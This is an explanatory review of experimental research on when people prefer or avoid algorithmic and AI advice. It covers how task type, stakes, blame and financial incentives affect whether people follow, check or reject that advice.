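Logg and colleagues designed their experiments to make that separation. Participants estimating a man's weight moved further towards the same advice when it was labelled "algorithm". The effect also appeared in forecasts of how high songs would rank in the American pop charts and of how attractive one person would find another. When Logg and colleagues described the attraction experiment to active behavioural researchers, the researchers predicted that participants would prefer the human advice.

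The result is compatible with the earlier one because these participants had not been shown the algorithm's errors. It is also narrower than the phrase "algorithm appreciation" suggests. The advice about the man's weight was the average of 415 people's guesses. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully describe the advice as coming from either people or an algorithm. They therefore compared two descriptions of a crowd's opinion, and did not test advice from a doctor, a colleague or anyone else whom people might have reason to trust.

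The type of task also matters. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, found that people trust algorithms more with objective tasks, which depend on measurable facts, than with subjective ones, which seem to call for intuition or personal opinion. When they ran real advertisements for financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on one for a human adviser and 1.6% on one for an algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. Their two field studies together reached more than 56,000 people and measured behaviour rather than what volunteers say in a laboratory, although a click shows only initial interest.

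This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' finding that people prefer an algorithm's opinion about romantic attraction, but participants in the two experiments had different tasks. Logg's participants predicted a stranger's tastes and compared the algorithm with 48 other strangers. Those who saw the advertisements were considering help with their own love lives and could have had a human adviser. People may accept that statistics predict what strangers like and still want a person to advise them.

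How objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described. Castelo and colleagues asked people to use an algorithm's prediction of a stock index, telling some that numerical indicators drive stock prices and others that feelings do. Reliance was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap almost disappeared (0.40 and 0.36) when people had first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. People seem to avoid algorithms for subjective tasks because they think machines lack the necessary abilities. Those beliefs should change as people see what current AI can do, so these 2019 figures may not hold today.

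Castelo and colleagues also report that people were less willing to trust algorithms with more consequential tasks. This is only weak evidence that higher stakes make people warier. Diagnosing a disease has graver consequences than recommending a film, but it is also more personal, and most people have less experience of letting an algorithm do it. Familiarity had a separate effect in this research. Only experiments that change the seriousness of a single task can show whether the stakes themselves put people off.

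### Better than whom?

Much of the disagreement between findings of aversion and findings of appreciation comes from what the algorithm is compared with. People tend to favor an algorithm over an anonymous crowd or another participant, unless they have just seen it fail. Logg and colleagues found that people are less likely to favor it over their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues saw a similar difference between experiments and suggested that aversion is strongest among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, although overconfidence could also explain the difference.

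People are also more likely to reject a machine's advice when the alternative is a human expert. In Promberger and Baron (2006), people who imagined being patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. Önkal and co-authors (2009) found that people gave more weight to experts' forecasts than to statistical ones. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since an expert may have information that the program lacks.

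People can therefore prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but a doctor's advice to the algorithm's, without changing their opinion of the algorithm. To isolate a reaction to machines themselves, researchers have to keep the advice or service constant and change only the label. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a case from 2019 in which a chatbot sold as well as a professional human agent, but customers bought less once it disclosed that it was a machine. This aversion to the label is the opposite of what Logg and colleagues found with numerical advice.

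Other recent experiments find no general preference for humans or algorithms. According to *In Praise of Computation*, people who chose between a human and an algorithm in a variety of settings split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not change their choice. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found that they did not systematically favour the human ones. People may resist an algorithm less when they are judging its written answer than when they are handing it a decision.

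### The pooled evidence

The most thorough attempt to reconcile these results is a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues (2025), *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* It covers 163 studies, 82,078 participants, and 93 kinds of decision, from fraud detection to cancer diagnosis. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI only if they see it as more capable than humans and think the decision does not need to be tailored to an individual.

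Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations; otherwise, they preferred humans by an average of 0.50. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the averages for each combination of conditions, excluding eight outliers. Positive numbers indicate a preference for AI.

| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
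|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

In the top right cell, people preferred humans even though they thought AI was more capable. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people see themselves as unique and doubt that AI can understand their personal situation. Clinicians raised a similar objection to Meehl's formulas.

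The framework works better than the distinction between analytical and emotional tasks. The researchers had 13 people rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, and no combination that used these ratings significantly predicted a preference for AI. This result is compatible with the view of Castelo and colleagues that subjective tasks put people off because they doubt that machines can do them. If they are right, perceived capability is the more direct cause, and the type of task matters mainly because people use it to judge capability.

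Results vary widely between studies. Even in the combination most favourable to AI, the 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a well-run experiment could still find a mild preference for humans. The preference for AI was stronger when studies measured attitudes rather than behaviour, when the AI was a physical robot rather than an algorithm without a body, when each participant saw only the AI or only the human, and in countries with low unemployment. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use, which does not fit the expectation that familiarity with technology cures aversion.

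These numbers measure preferences, and most of them are not evidence of error. Many of the studies are about how people feel towards hotel robots, automated job interviews or news stories written by software, which has little to do with advice. Few people in such studies know whether the machine is better. The articles also date from 2022 or earlier, and their conclusions may not apply to people who use chatbots every day. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* notes that experimenters in this field have typically fixed the algorithm's behaviour in advance and presented its advice as a number or a short recommendation.

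Other syntheses also address more specific questions than whether people like or dislike AI in general. *From Tools to Agents* pools 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and separates AI used as a tool from AI that acts partly on its own. It too includes capability among the characteristics that matter for acceptance. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, compare types of AI and areas of application, and examine how resistance has changed over the years.

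The effect of high stakes is hard to separate from the desire for personal treatment. Medical diagnosis, therapy and job interviews have high stakes, and they are also the cases in which people most want someone to consider them as individuals. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people let Google Maps choose their route, while patients prefer doctors who do not consult an algorithm. A wrong turn does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, but the choice of route also doesn't depend on who is driving. Either difference could explain the aversion to algorithms in medicine, and people might be willing to use an algorithm for a serious but impersonal decision.

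## Do people avoid algorithms when a decision is described as serious?

A common claim is that people trust algorithms less as the stakes rise. In the abstract of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) present this as a finding of earlier research, but they cite no study for it. They list knowledge, trust, confidence, task difficulty and time pressure as influences on reliance, but not stakes. Their own experiment doesn't test the claim either, because they varied the advice and the difficulty of the task but not the stakes.

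People who are wary of an algorithm might check its advice more carefully, or they might refuse it in favour of a human who is right less often. Most of the evidence concerns refusal. In these studies, researchers tell participants how often an algorithm and a human expert succeed, describe a situation as trivial or serious, and ask which they would use. Participants have no advice to check, and the people a failure would harm are imaginary.

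### Six services with the same odds

In the 2023 experiment by Filiz and colleagues, 143 students at a German university imagined running a business that sold one of six services. Each student chose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide it, knowing that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. Students earned €2 for taking part and another €4 if the service succeeded. To determine success, a card was drawn from a pack of ten, which held seven winning cards if the student had chosen the algorithm and six if the student had chosen the experts. Choosing the experts therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, regardless of the service.

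Students chose the algorithm less often when the decision was more serious. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that students would think harder about serious decisions. The table lists the services by how serious the students rated them, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average rating of seriousness | Share who chose the human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | 5.5 | 24.0% |
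| Matchmaking on a dating site | 6.3 | 25.0% |
| Choosing recipes for meal boxes | 7.9 | 39.1% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 54.5% |
| Driving passengers | 8.9 | 48.0% |
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 45.8% |

For the three services at the bottom, which the researchers classed as serious, 49% of students chose the experts, compared with 29% for the other three. If seriousness made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in 70 experiments (p = 0.014). For each extra point of rated seriousness, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 7.3.

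The experiment's weakness is that the services differ in much more than seriousness. Computers have forecast the weather for decades, while probably few of these students had ridden in a driverless car. Filiz and colleagues tried to address this by comparing choices under all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. Dividing them by seriousness produced the largest difference in choices, followed by dividing them by how established the technology was (p = 0.056).

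This check can't separate seriousness from any other feature those three services share. Driving, reading scans and assessing case files also raise moral questions, for example, so grouping the services that way would give the same split. The researchers list morality, complexity and subjectivity as possible explanations. With only about 24 students per service, comparisons between individual rows of the table are also unreliable.

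Other comparisons across tasks are less consistent. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 417 people how far they would trust AI with 27 tasks, from evaluating jokes to diagnosing disease. On average, people trusted it about as much with consequential tasks as with the others. More conservative participants trusted AI slightly less with consequential tasks, but political views made no difference to trust with the others. The average result fits poorly with the earlier finding by Castelo and his co-authors that people were warier of algorithms for consequential tasks.

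### Changing only the consequences

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, gave 150 students at the same university a single task and varied only the stakes. The students imagined being managers at a large company that needed outside advice on a complicated decision. They could follow either an experienced and respected management consultant, who succeeds in 60 out of 100 such decisions, or a specialised computer program, which succeeds in 70.

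Half the students read that the decision would change the company's turnover and profit only minimally. The other half read that success would improve both significantly, while failure would damage them dramatically and might destroy the company. The students' own stakes were the same in both versions. They earned €1 if their chosen adviser succeeded and nothing otherwise, and choosing the consultant reduced their earnings by 10 cents on average.

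The paper gives the choices of all the students and of the business students. Subtracting the business students' choices from the total gives the last row of this table.

| Share who chose the consultant | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| All 150 students | 17.3% (13 of 75) | 30.7% (23 of 75) |
| 99 business students | 11.5% (6 of 52) | 36.2% (17 of 47) |
| 51 other students | 30.4% (7 of 23) | 21.4% (6 of 28) |

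Across all students, the difference of 13 percentage points has a p-value of 0.056, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 27 points. Filiz and colleagues call the result significant at a more lenient threshold of 0.10. They had predicted the direction of the effect beforehand, which counts in their favour.

The result was much clearer among the business students (p = 0.008), and the researchers suggest that they were more familiar with decisions of this kind. But the other students chose the program more often when the consequences were serious. There were too few of them to show that the serious consequences caused this, but their choices don't support a general rule about how people respond to stakes. Most students (69%) still chose the program in the serious version.

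Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, got a stronger result by describing the same payoffs as losses or gains. They first had 200 students earn money in a tedious coding task. Half received €5 in cash and then made an investment decision that could cost them €3 of it. The other half received €2 and could win €3 more. Everyone chose between a robo-adviser with a 30% failure rate and a human expert on capital markets with a 40% failure rate.

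Whether they faced a gain or a loss, students ended up with €2 or €5, and the robo-adviser paid 30 cents more on average than the human expert. Yet 23% of the students who faced a loss chose the human expert, compared with 9% of those who faced a gain (p = 0.007). The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought fear of a loss would push people towards the better adviser.

The same €3 depended on the choice in both groups, so this is evidence about how serious a decision feels rather than about higher stakes. The experiment is also not fully independent of the company experiment. Both ran in the same laboratory during the same two weeks, and business students made up about two thirds of the participants in each, so some people may have taken part in both. Bizer and colleagues also note a conflicting result from Lin and co-authors (2023), who found that trust in a computer's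 recommendations did not depend on whether people faced gains or losses.

Two other studies found no effect of described stakes. In one, according to Filiz and colleagues, Renier and colleagues (2021) varied how much an algorithm's error harmed people, such as those wrongly denied a job or a loan. Participants did not demand more improvement to the algorithm when the harm was greater.

The other null result comes from a 2023 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics. Its author asked 384 people in the UK to imagine a low-stakes or high-stakes investment and say what share of the savings they would put into it. Participants then received advice, supposedly from a human financial adviser or an AI-powered one, and could revise their answer. They gave the human's advice an average weight of 0.61 and the AI's 0.45. But the weight on the AI's advice was nearly the same for low stakes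 (0.46) as for high stakes (0.44).

The thesis had more participants than any of the three German experiments, but it was a weaker test of algorithm aversion. The advice was always close to the participant's own first answer, so following it required only a small change. Participants could also lower the stakes themselves by investing less, and they invested 25% of the savings in the high-stakes scenario and 42% in the low-stakes one. The German students had to let either an algorithm or a human determine the whole outcome. People may be reluctant to hand a serious decision to an algorithm but still be willing to adjust their own decision in response to its advice.

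### Is medicine different?

The claim seems most plausible in medicine, because a wrong diagnosis can kill. In a series of experiments reported in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2019) found that people preferred a human healthcare provider to an AI one when the two were otherwise equal. In one experiment, participants weighed the type of provider against its accuracy (81% to 87%) and its price ($20 to $60). The type of provider mattered most, closely followed by accuracy, and price mattered much less.

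Members of the team wrote in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don’t Patients Trust It?* that patients preferred a human even at a greater risk of a wrong diagnosis or a surgical complication. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, looked at the same data and disagreed. Whenever the AI had the better record, participants' average preference ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference and higher numbers favoured the AI.

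In these experiments, participants preferred a better AI to a worse human, but less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agree that people don't always reject medical AI. They say that people see being an AI as a drawback in a provider, but that a large enough advantage in accuracy can outweigh it. So the results are poor evidence that patients will refuse a much better machine because their health is at stake.

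They are also weak evidence that refusal rises with the stakes. Chen Xing's *Notes on Longoni et al (2019)* calls the paper's evidence of stronger resistance in high-stakes medical decisions preliminary. Pezzo and Beckstead's averages show no steady trend. When the AI was slightly better than the human, people favoured it more for implanting a pacemaker (5.25) than for skin-cancer screening (4.64). When it was much better, they favoured it more for the screening (5.97) than for the pacemaker (5.48).

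Longoni and Bonezzi attribute the resistance to the worry that AI will overlook the individual, which they call uniqueness neglect. People stopped resisting when the AI's care was personalised, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. Personalising the care or adding a doctor does not make an illness less serious, so a serious condition is not enough by itself to turn people against AI.

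### What refusal costs

The evidence that described seriousness increases refusal is suggestive but thin. If the effect is real, it is costly, because the same advantage in accuracy is worth more when more depends on it. Let *L* be the difference in value between success and failure. The average cost of choosing the expert is:

expected cost = (0.70 − 0.60) × *L*

Choosing the expert over the algorithm loses, on average, 40 cents when €4 is at stake and €10,000 when €100,000 is at stake. If each failure caused one death, choosing the expert for 1,000 decisions would lead to 100 more deaths than choosing the algorithm. People refuse the algorithm most often when refusing does the most harm, a pattern Filiz and colleagues call "the tragedy of algorithm aversion".

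A fixed dislike of algorithms would make people refuse them less often as the stakes rise. Suppose someone would pay €5 to avoid using an algorithm whose advantage over an expert is worth a tenth of the amount at stake. That person should choose the expert when less than €50 is at stake and the algorithm when more is. For refusal to become more common as the stakes rise, people's dislike has to grow faster than the stakes do, or they have to doubt that the algorithm is better.

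Risk aversion doesn't justify refusing the program either. In the company experiment, the only possible outcomes were success and failure, and each had the same consequences whichever adviser the student chose. The program failed 30% of the time and the other adviser 40%, so the more a student feared bankruptcy, the more reason they had to choose the program.

The students themselves, however, did not lose more money by refusing the program when the decision was described as serious. Refusing it lost them an average of 10 cents, so they could express their unease about machines making serious decisions at little expense. Experiments with larger real rewards could test whether they would give up much more. The results so far are better evidence of what people feel is appropriate than of how much they would sacrifice for it.

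### Could the caution be reasonable?

A buyer may have good reason to doubt a stated success rate, since a vendor may have measured its 70% on easy cases or at a company unlike the buyer's. Suppose a manager would have guessed that the program succeeds 50% of the time and the consultant 65%. If she averages her guesses with the stated rates of 70% and 60%, she will estimate 60% for the program and 62.5% for the consultant. It would then be rational for her to choose the consultant, even if she has no hostility to machines.

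This is a good defence of refusal in general, but it doesn't explain why refusal should rise with the stakes. A manager who doubts the 70% figure has the same reason to doubt it when the decision is minor. Testing the program is more worthwhile when the stakes are higher, so a company whose survival is in question should test it before relying on it, but the students had no way to do this.

Doubts about success rates better explain the differences among the six services, because people have good reason to expect more from a weather program than from a driverless car. But even students who doubted real driverless cars had no financial reason to choose the human, because the cards fixed the odds of being paid.

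A stronger defence is that a success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions the expert makes 400 errors, all ordinary, and the algorithm makes 300, three of which are catastrophes that each do 50 times as much damage as an ordinary error. The algorithm's total damage is 297 + (3 × 50) = 447, compared with 400 for the expert. The three catastrophes reverse the ranking, but a trial with 100 decisions would probably not include any of them.

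This argument depends on the stakes because errors in some tasks cannot be catastrophic. A bad recipe can at worst ruin a dinner, but the worst misreading of a scan is far more harmful than a typical one. Castelo and Ward draw on research that separates how likely people think a bad outcome is from how much they dread it. In one of their experiments, people rated the risk of letting AI drive a car at 64 out of 100 and the risk of letting it recommend music at 21. People who respond to dread may be roughly accounting for severe errors that are hidden in an average.

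Organisations have a further reason for caution. If hundreds of hospitals use the same program, one flaw can harm patients in all of them, whereas doctors are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

However, refusing an algorithm on these grounds is reasonable only if its worst errors are worse or more frequent than the expert's. Human experts make catastrophic errors too, so a hospital should compare the severity of the expert's and the algorithm's errors rather than assume that the algorithm's are worse. The argument also doesn't justify the students' choices in the company experiment, because their instructions described the same consequences of failure for both advisers.

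### Who gets the blame?

The person who chooses an adviser is often not the one who bears the loss, and may care more about having to explain it. A manager who follows a respected consultant and fails can say that anyone would have done the same. One who follows a computer program may have a harder time. With the success rates from the experiments, the expert fails 40% of the time and the algorithm 30%, so the manager can expect less blame with the expert if:

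0.40 × blame for the expert's failure < 0.30 × blame for the algorithm's failure

This is true whenever a manager would get more than a third more blame for a failed algorithm than for a failed expert. Unlike doubt about the success rate, blame can explain why people would refuse the algorithm more often as the stakes rise on the same task. A threat to the company's survival makes people ask who chose to use the algorithm, while a minor dip in profit does not. Choosing the expert may then be rational for a manager who wants to avoid criticism, but it is bad for the company, which faces more failures.

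The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, studied whether people would instead use an algorithm to avoid responsibility for unpleasant decisions. They asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany to imagine being senior managers and predict how well ten software engineers would perform. Some participants read that the company would dismiss engineers with low scores, and others that it would promote those with high scores. Both groups could make the predictions themselves or leave them to an algorithm that was about equally accurate.

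Participants delegated dismissals to the algorithm slightly more often (25.0%) than promotions (20.6%), but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.37). Seeing the algorithm's practice forecasts had a larger effect, cutting delegation from 30% to 15%. There is little sign that people used the algorithm as a scapegoat, and no sign that they avoided it when someone's job was at risk. The lack of avoidance counts mildly against the claim that people avoid algorithms when the stakes are high. But participants could choose only between the algorithm and their own judgment, so nobody could choose a human expert in order to share the blame.

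In the student thesis, when the stakes were high, participants gave a human adviser's suggestion a weight of 0.73 if they were investing someone else's money and 0.51 if they were investing their own. The weight on the AI's suggestion hardly differed (0.43 and 0.45). People may want to share responsibility for another person's money with a human when the risk is large. But the author had not predicted this pattern, and it was clear only when the advice was to invest more.

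Longoni and Bonezzi considered whether people prefer human medical providers because they want to pass on responsibility. According to Chen Xing's notes, people's worry that an algorithm would overlook what makes them unique explained the preference better. That may be because patients mostly choose for themselves and don't have to answer to anyone else if the choice goes wrong. Managers, doctors and officials do have to answer to others, but none of these experiments made participants justify a failure to anyone.

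## Do people check AI advice more when they have something to lose?

In the experiments that only described the stakes, people chose an adviser for an imaginary business or patient. Other researchers have put participants' own money at risk or told them they would have to justify their decisions. Most of these researchers also showed the advice case by case, so participants could examine each recommendation instead of accepting or refusing the adviser as a whole.

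People with more to lose could react to AI advice in three ways. They could check it more carefully, and so accept less wrong advice but about as much right advice as before. They could become more cautious in general and accept less of both. Or they could follow the AI more, if they thought it gave them the best chance of being right. An experiment needs both right and wrong advice to distinguish these reactions, but the largest set of experiments included almost no right advice.

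### Ten cents a question

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, but stronger models often got most of the questions right, so the results don't show how often chatbots mislead people in general.

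No money depended on the answers in the first two experiments. People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other. People who could ask the AI declined to answer 6% and 3%.

In the other three experiments, half the participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the third experiment, they were told this rule once, at the start. In the fourth, they were reminded of it before every question. In the fifth, they were also reminded before every question, and the AI's answer appeared automatically.

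| | No AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, no money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Third experiment: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Fourth experiment: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Fourth experiment: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Fifth experiment: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Fifth experiment: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

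When money was at stake, people asked for advice less often and gave more correct answers. The average number of requests fell from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in the third experiment, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in the fourth. In the fifth experiment, people were shown the advice without asking for it, and the share of correct answers still doubled when money was at stake, so some people must have rejected advice they had seen.

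People accepted less wrong advice when they had something to lose, but we can't tell how they avoided it. The researchers did not record whether people looked the answers up elsewhere. Because nearly all the advice was wrong, people would score better whether they compared each answer with their memory of the film or distrusted everything the AI produced. For the same reason, the experiments can't show how the stakes would have affected acceptance of correct advice.

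Money did much less to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". Marcoccia and her co-authors had predicted that it would make people decline to answer more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed such a weakening. But people with AI declined so rarely that even a fourfold increase, from 2% to 8%, left them far below the 41% rate among people without it.

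In the fourth experiment, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% wrongly, and lost an average of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question lost nothing. People with AI kept answering because they felt sure. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence, people with AI gave an average rating of 73.5 out of 100 with money at stake, compared with 37.7 for people without AI.

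### Right and wrong advice together

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Such answers are easy to check for anyone who thinks of checking. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others.

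The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with a chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the problems, while people with one solved 71% when it was set to give the right answer and 32% when it was set to give a wrong one. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

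Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people deliberately hand over part of a task, as with a calculator. The distinction is reasonable, but their data don't measure it, because Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer a participant took from the chatbot as surrender without observing how much thought came first. People without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, so some participants had probably reached the tempting answer themselves before the chatbot confirmed it. The fall from 46% to 32% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80%.

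A later experiment with 450 people tested whether incentives would help. Half earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each problem whether they were right. The first two rows of this table cover only problems where people consulted the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
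| Wrong advice rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Problems solved, chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved, chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Problems solved, no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

These participants rejected twice as much wrong advice and accepted slightly more right advice. General caution can't explain that pattern, so it is the best evidence that people with something to gain become more selective. They still followed the chatbot's advice in 58% of the cases where it was wrong.

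It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the money, because everyone who received incentives also received feedback. Feedback shows people that the chatbot makes mistakes, and might have made them more careful without any payment. People also became much better at the problems themselves, and the last row of the table shows that this gain was even larger than the gain on problems where the chatbot was wrong. This suggests that they weren't only examining the advice more closely. Someone who has worked out that the ball costs 5 cents can reject the answer "10 cents" without distrusting the chatbot.

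### When time is short

Researchers who study automation bias expect busy people to follow wrong advice more often. Shaw and Nave tested this with 485 people. About half had 30 seconds for each problem, and the rest had as long as they liked.

The time limit did not make people defer more to the chatbot. Among those who consulted it, the timed group followed 72% of its wrong answers and the untimed group followed 75%. For right answers, the figures were 67% and 80%. The gap between the groups was larger for right answers than for wrong ones, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people in the timed group may have run out of time before they could enter an answer.

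The time limit mainly made people worse at reasoning for themselves. Working without the chatbot, they solved 33% of problems under time pressure and 47% without time pressure. Pooling their experiments, Shaw and Nave found that timed participants who resisted a wrong answer from the chatbot usually failed to find the right one. So a tight deadline can lead to more errors even if people are just as willing to overrule the chatbot. But correct advice is also especially helpful under a deadline. People who used the chatbot regularly solved 71% of the timed problems on which it was right, more than twice the unaided rate.

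### Pressure on a task that people can't do

Incentives helped in that experiment because people did better when they tried harder. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) applied pressure in a task where extra effort did not help. Online workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again, with no feedback. The AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers chose examples so that it was wrong on half of them.

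Some participants received fixed pay. Others started with a bonus and lost $0.80 of $2 for each mistake on half of the reviews, and $0.10 of $1 for each mistake on the rest. The researchers eventually gave everyone the same $5, but people made their decisions under the announced rule.

The subtitle of the paper's first version, "Performance Pressure Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making", claims too much. In the main experiment, 85 people gave usable answers. Compared with people on fixed pay, those who could lose $0.80 were more likely to switch to right advice (p = 0.008), but no better at rejecting wrong advice (p = 0.995). Those who could lose $0.10 were worse at rejecting it (p = 0.013). The abstract reports that people discounted wrong advice more often when the stakes were higher, but that result compares the $0.80 reviews with the $0.10 ones, not with fixed pay. All these effects were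 tiny, and accuracy did not improve.

Accuracy probably could not improve much, because participants were right only 48% to 49% of the time, no better than chance. People who can't tell a fake review from a genuine one can't tell whether the AI's verdict is right, however much they stand to lose. Pressure may then make them rely on whatever help is available. In a second experiment with 76 people, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. People under pressure were again worse at rejecting wrong advice than people on fixed pay, although the difference was clear only for the $0.10 reviews.

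Haduong and Smith revised their conclusion in February 2025. In the second version, with 302 people and a 30-second limit as an additional source of pressure, they report that pressure can improve or worsen how people use advice, depending on the kind of explanation given with the advice. This conclusion is more plausible than the original claim and fits the first version's data better.

### When the machine knows more

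Pressure to perform can also correct the opposite error. In *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2026), almost 1,500 people estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. About a third worked without an algorithm. The others made an estimate, saw the algorithm's estimate and then gave a final one. Some people in each group received fixed pay, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed in a tournament.

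Participants would have done well to adopt the algorithm's price almost unchanged. When the researchers predicted the true prices from both sets of estimates, the coefficient was about 0.87 for the algorithm's estimates and 0.05 or less for the participants' own first estimates.

Pay for accuracy raised the weight people gave the algorithm's advice by 0.14 for the first apartment and about 0.09 for the later ones. Tournament pay raised it by less, between 0.05 and 0.07. Higher stakes therefore made people more willing to accept advice that was mostly good. The experiment had no separate set of wrong recommendations, so it can't show whether people would have accepted those more readily too.

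The result contradicts older findings. Greiner and colleagues note that in Arkes et al. (1986) and Ashton (1990), incentives made people use formulas less, apparently because those who wanted to do well put their effort into their own judgment instead. Participants in the Vienna experiment also worked harder on their own estimates, but then relied on the algorithm more.

Among people who received the algorithm's advice, those paid for accuracy spent about 6 seconds longer on each first estimate, before they had seen its price. They spent less than one extra second on the final estimate, a difference that could be due to chance, so the added effort did not go into studying the advice. They also didn't rate the algorithm as significantly more credible. Making a serious attempt to price an apartment may have shown them how little they knew.

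The description of the algorithm also mattered. The researchers told some participants that it combined a statistical model with the judgment of five people who knew the Viennese property market. This raised the weight that participants on fixed pay gave to advice for the first apartment by 0.09, but made almost no difference to those paid for accuracy. A reassuring description and a financial reward seem to be partial substitutes, perhaps because people with money at stake were already willing to use the advice.

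Advice made the estimates much more accurate, but in the published analysis the further gain from incentives was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. An early abstract of the study had reported that incentives improved performance. More reliance on the algorithm should have reduced errors, but people differed so much in their first estimates and in how far they revised them that a small average shift towards the algorithm was hard to detect in the final errors.

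### Paying people to think for themselves

An employer worried about over-reliance on AI could reward independent work directly. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with an AI's answer and a confidence rating for that answer. Participants could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves by choosing from 16 categories.

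The maximum payout was £1.80 for everyone, but the three groups of 60 earned it differently. The first group received 3 pence more per correct answer than the others, at 6 pence. The second received 3 pence, plus a bonus of 3 pence if they had solved the problem themselves. The third also received 3 pence, but could earn a bonus of 6 pence only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

| Share of photographs on which people accepted the AI's answer | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
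|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| AI better than humans | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| Humans better than AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |

Both bonuses reduced acceptance of the AI's answers for every kind of photograph, including those where the AI was better. The overall figures exaggerate the drop, because the researchers gave more weight to participants who behaved consistently, such as those who never accepted an answer. This weighting is why the flat-bonus group's overall acceptance rate can be lower than its rate for every kind of photograph.

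People in the flat-bonus group also often chose to solve the problem themselves but then entered the AI's answer, so some of them only appeared to work independently. A match doesn't prove that they copied the answer, since the person and the AI could both have been right, but several participants admitted that they had done this for the money. This would explain why accuracy did not suffer on the photographs where the AI was better, even though people appeared to reject its advice.

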